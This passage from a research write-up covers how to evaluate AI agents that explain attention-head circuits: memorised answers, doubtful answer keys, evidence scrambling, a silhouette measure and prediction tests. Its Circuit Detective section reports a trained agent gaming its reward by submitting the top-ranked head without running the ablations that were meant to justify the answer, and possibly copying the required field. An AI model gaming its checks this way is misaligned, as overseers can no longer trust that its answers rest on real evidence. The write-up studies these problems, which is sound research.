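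To see what the agent gained from choosing its own experiments, Haklay and colleagues built a one-pass baseline. The same model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote its explanation directly from a fixed set of attention patterns, logit-lens results and patching results for ten prompts. They picked the replacement prompts for patching at random.

The agent made 6,382 function calls in all. It did about as well as the baseline, and neither matched the human explanations consistently. Letting the agent choose its own experiments didn't raise this score, but that doesn't show interventions are useless, since the baseline also had patching results to work with. Parkhamchuk and Payne had a similar result with single features.

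Haklay and colleagues argue that the score does not measure the agent's main advantage, the ability to check whether a hypothesis holds on new inputs. For example, the agent replaced the two people in the indirect-object sentences with a company and a client, and concluded that the head it was studying responds only to human names. This finding does not raise the score, because the published description covers only the original task. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the extra experiments are beneficial. One way to look for a benefit would be to score the process directly, as MechEvalAgent does with plans and code.

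### When the answer key is doubtful

The agent may have been right in some of its disagreements with the published explanations. One of these was about the "previous-token head" that attended most to the previous token in only 42% of passages.

The circuit that recalls which object is in a box is a larger case. Its biggest group is 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues ran three tests on each head with 500 examples. In the first, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the right object in more than half of the examples. The rates ranged from 2% to 90%. The second test applied the logit lens to each head's output. For one head, the top prediction was a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of examples.

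In the third test, they replaced each head's output with its output on another prompt and counted how often this made the right object at least 1% more likely. That should be rare if the head normally promotes the right object, and it happened in only 3 to 18% of examples. However, this is a weakened test. Replacing the output of a head that does nothing would never make the right object more likely, so such a head would get a perfect result.

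The published label may still be a fair summary of what the 40 heads do together. But the judge model scores each head separately, so an agent can lose a point for accurately describing an unusual head and gain one for repeating the group's label.

### Answers from memory

The indirect-object circuit is so well known that an agent may be able to describe it from memory. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the circuit, without letting it run experiments or access the web. It named the original paper and listed attention heads by layer and number. It correctly listed all 16 heads in five classes, including the Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads, but added two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge model, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. For example, it listed two of the Duplicate Token Heads as previous-token heads.

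A model's use of memorized knowledge is easy to miss in practice. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms. One exception was the one-pass baseline's description of head 9 in layer 9 as a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could recite, so imperfect answers don't show that a model is working without memorized knowledge.

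A model may be able to guess a published explanation without having seen it. When the researchers asked about the box circuit, Claude said in every run that it did not recognize it. It still often proposed an algorithm like the published one, in which early heads link each object to its box and later heads find the right box and copy the object. The task has a limited number of sensible solutions, and a model trained on a lot of interpretability research can guess one of them.

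The agent's answer doesn't always come from memory, though. In the sample run on head 9 in layer 9, the agent relied on its own interpretation of the patching results, even though the same model can recite the published account, which would have given a better answer.

### Scrambling the evidence

Haklay and colleagues then tried to measure how much the explanations depended on the experiments, by corrupting the results before the model saw them. They shuffled the numbers in each result, for example by assigning a head's attention weights to random tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

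(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the results are real, and at α = 1 they are completely shuffled. The researchers tested the agent and the one-pass baseline on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small at α = 0 and at six levels from 0.5 to 1, three times each. Both systems' accuracy barely changed up to about α = 0.7 and then fell sharply.

If the explanations had come only from memory, noise would have made no difference, so they clearly depend at least partly on the experimental results. The flat part is harder to interpret, because either memory compensated for the damaged evidence or the model could still detect the real pattern through the noise.

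A rough calculation makes the second reading plausible. In one prompt, head 9 in layer 9 gave the recipient's name an attention weight of 0.81. At α = 0.7, the recipient keeps 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.24 from the real result, while a random token typically gets about 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57 from the shuffled one. The false peak in a single prompt is more than twice as high as the true one. But if each prompt is shuffled differently, the false peak moves around while the true one stays on the recipient. Averaged over many prompts of 14 tokens each, the recipient would get about 0.29 and every other token about 0.05, a difference that is easy to spot. At α = 0.9 the averages would be 0.15 and 0.07, and with only ten prompts, random variation could hide the difference.

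This doesn't rule out memory, since both explanations could be true. The sharp fall doesn't rule it out either, because the agent is told to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may follow noisy results even when they contradict what it remembers. When the results are clean and agree with the published account, memory could still help the agent choose the right interpretation.

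A better test would keep the results intact but change their labels. When the agent requests results for head 6 in layer 8, an S-Inhibition Head, the software could secretly return those for head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover that works at the same token. The agent's memory and the experimental evidence would then support different answers.

### Judging groups without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no human explanations. If two heads have the same function, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the target model's output. A good grouping should therefore put heads together when such replacements have little effect.

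For each pair of heads, they separately swap the matrices for where a head attends (query and key) and for what it writes (value and output). After each swap they compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, using 40 examples of the task. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far two probability distributions are from their average, and is 0 when the two distributions are identical. KQ and OV are the two kinds of swap.

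The researchers then calculate a silhouette score for the grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads.

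The table gives the average scores over repeated runs, with the best run in brackets. It omits the end-year circuit because all of that circuit's heads belong to one published group, which leaves nothing to separate.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
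| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

Both systems did better than random grouping on all five circuits, but their average scores were close to zero or below it. The agent scored higher than the baseline on the two indirect-object circuits and slightly lower on the other three, so this measure doesn't show a consistent benefit from its experiments either. On three circuits, the best run scored higher than the published groups. The agent might have found a better grouping, but the best of many runs will score well partly by luck.

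Haklay and colleagues checked the measure by testing whether runs with higher silhouette scores also agreed more with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three others. For Pythia-160M it was 0.03, indistinguishable from no relationship.

The measure doesn't assess the explanations, which is a large gap. If someone replaced every description with nonsense but kept the groups, the score would stay the same. The measure also doesn't detect memorization, so an agent that recited the published groups would score well. Haklay and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

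The distance can mislead too. Two heads that barely affect the output will seem interchangeable whatever they do, because swapping their weights changes almost nothing. Backup heads could cause this problem. Two heads in different layers could also do the same job but take inputs in different forms, so swapping them would disrupt the model. The measure is probably most useful for choosing between several groupings of the same circuit, but someone still has to test the descriptions afterward.

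### Asking for predictions instead

Another way to avoid doubtful labels is to ask for predictions and check them. In August 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation in which an agent reads a transcript of a model's behaviour and estimates the probability that a specific edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. The researchers run the model on the edited prompt to find the right answer, so nobody has to decide which explanation is correct.

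Agents with interpretability tools predicted no better than agents without them. An agent can therefore do as well on these questions by reading the transcript as by looking inside the model. The questions concern a model's overall behaviour, and a similar test for a circuit would need questions about interventions on individual components. For example, the agent might have to predict the running-fraction model's exact answer after a patch it had not run. A merely plausible explanation would be more likely to fail this test.

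### Training an agent to collect causal evidence

Training agents on final answers may teach them to skip the experiments. *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?* describes a small example, Circuit Detective, a training environment from a 48-hour hackathon. In it, a language model with about 2 billion parameters investigates a toy transformer. The language model can list the attention heads that score highest on a behavioural measure, ablate a head, and submit the head it considers responsible.

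In the first phase, the right answer was always the same head. The agent learned to submit the top entry on the list. After training, it succeeded in 79% of runs but ablated a head in only about 6%.

The developer then changed the reward so that the agent got full credit only if it had ablated the head it submitted and the ablation had clearly changed the toy model's behaviour. A correct answer without this evidence still earned a little credit. The agent submitted the right head in 83% of 48 runs but met the causal requirement in none of them. When the developer made the reward stricter, the agent ablated heads in 96% of runs but submitted an answer in only 2%.

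The developer solved this in a simpler task with two candidate heads, where the higher-ranked one was a decoy. The environment now prompted the agent to submit an answer once it had ablated both heads, and the developer added many training examples of that step. The trained agent submitted the right head with causal evidence in 97.7% of 256 runs. It had already reached about 95% from the examples, before any reinforcement learning.

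The agent had clearly learned the procedure, but it is less clear that it had learned to interpret the ablations. The environment's new message included a field for the head that the agent had to submit, so the agent may only have needed to copy it. When the developer varied which head was responsible, the agent learned to ablate or to submit, but not to do both in the right order. Training on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small raised its score for naming the right heads from 0 to 0.006 out of 1.
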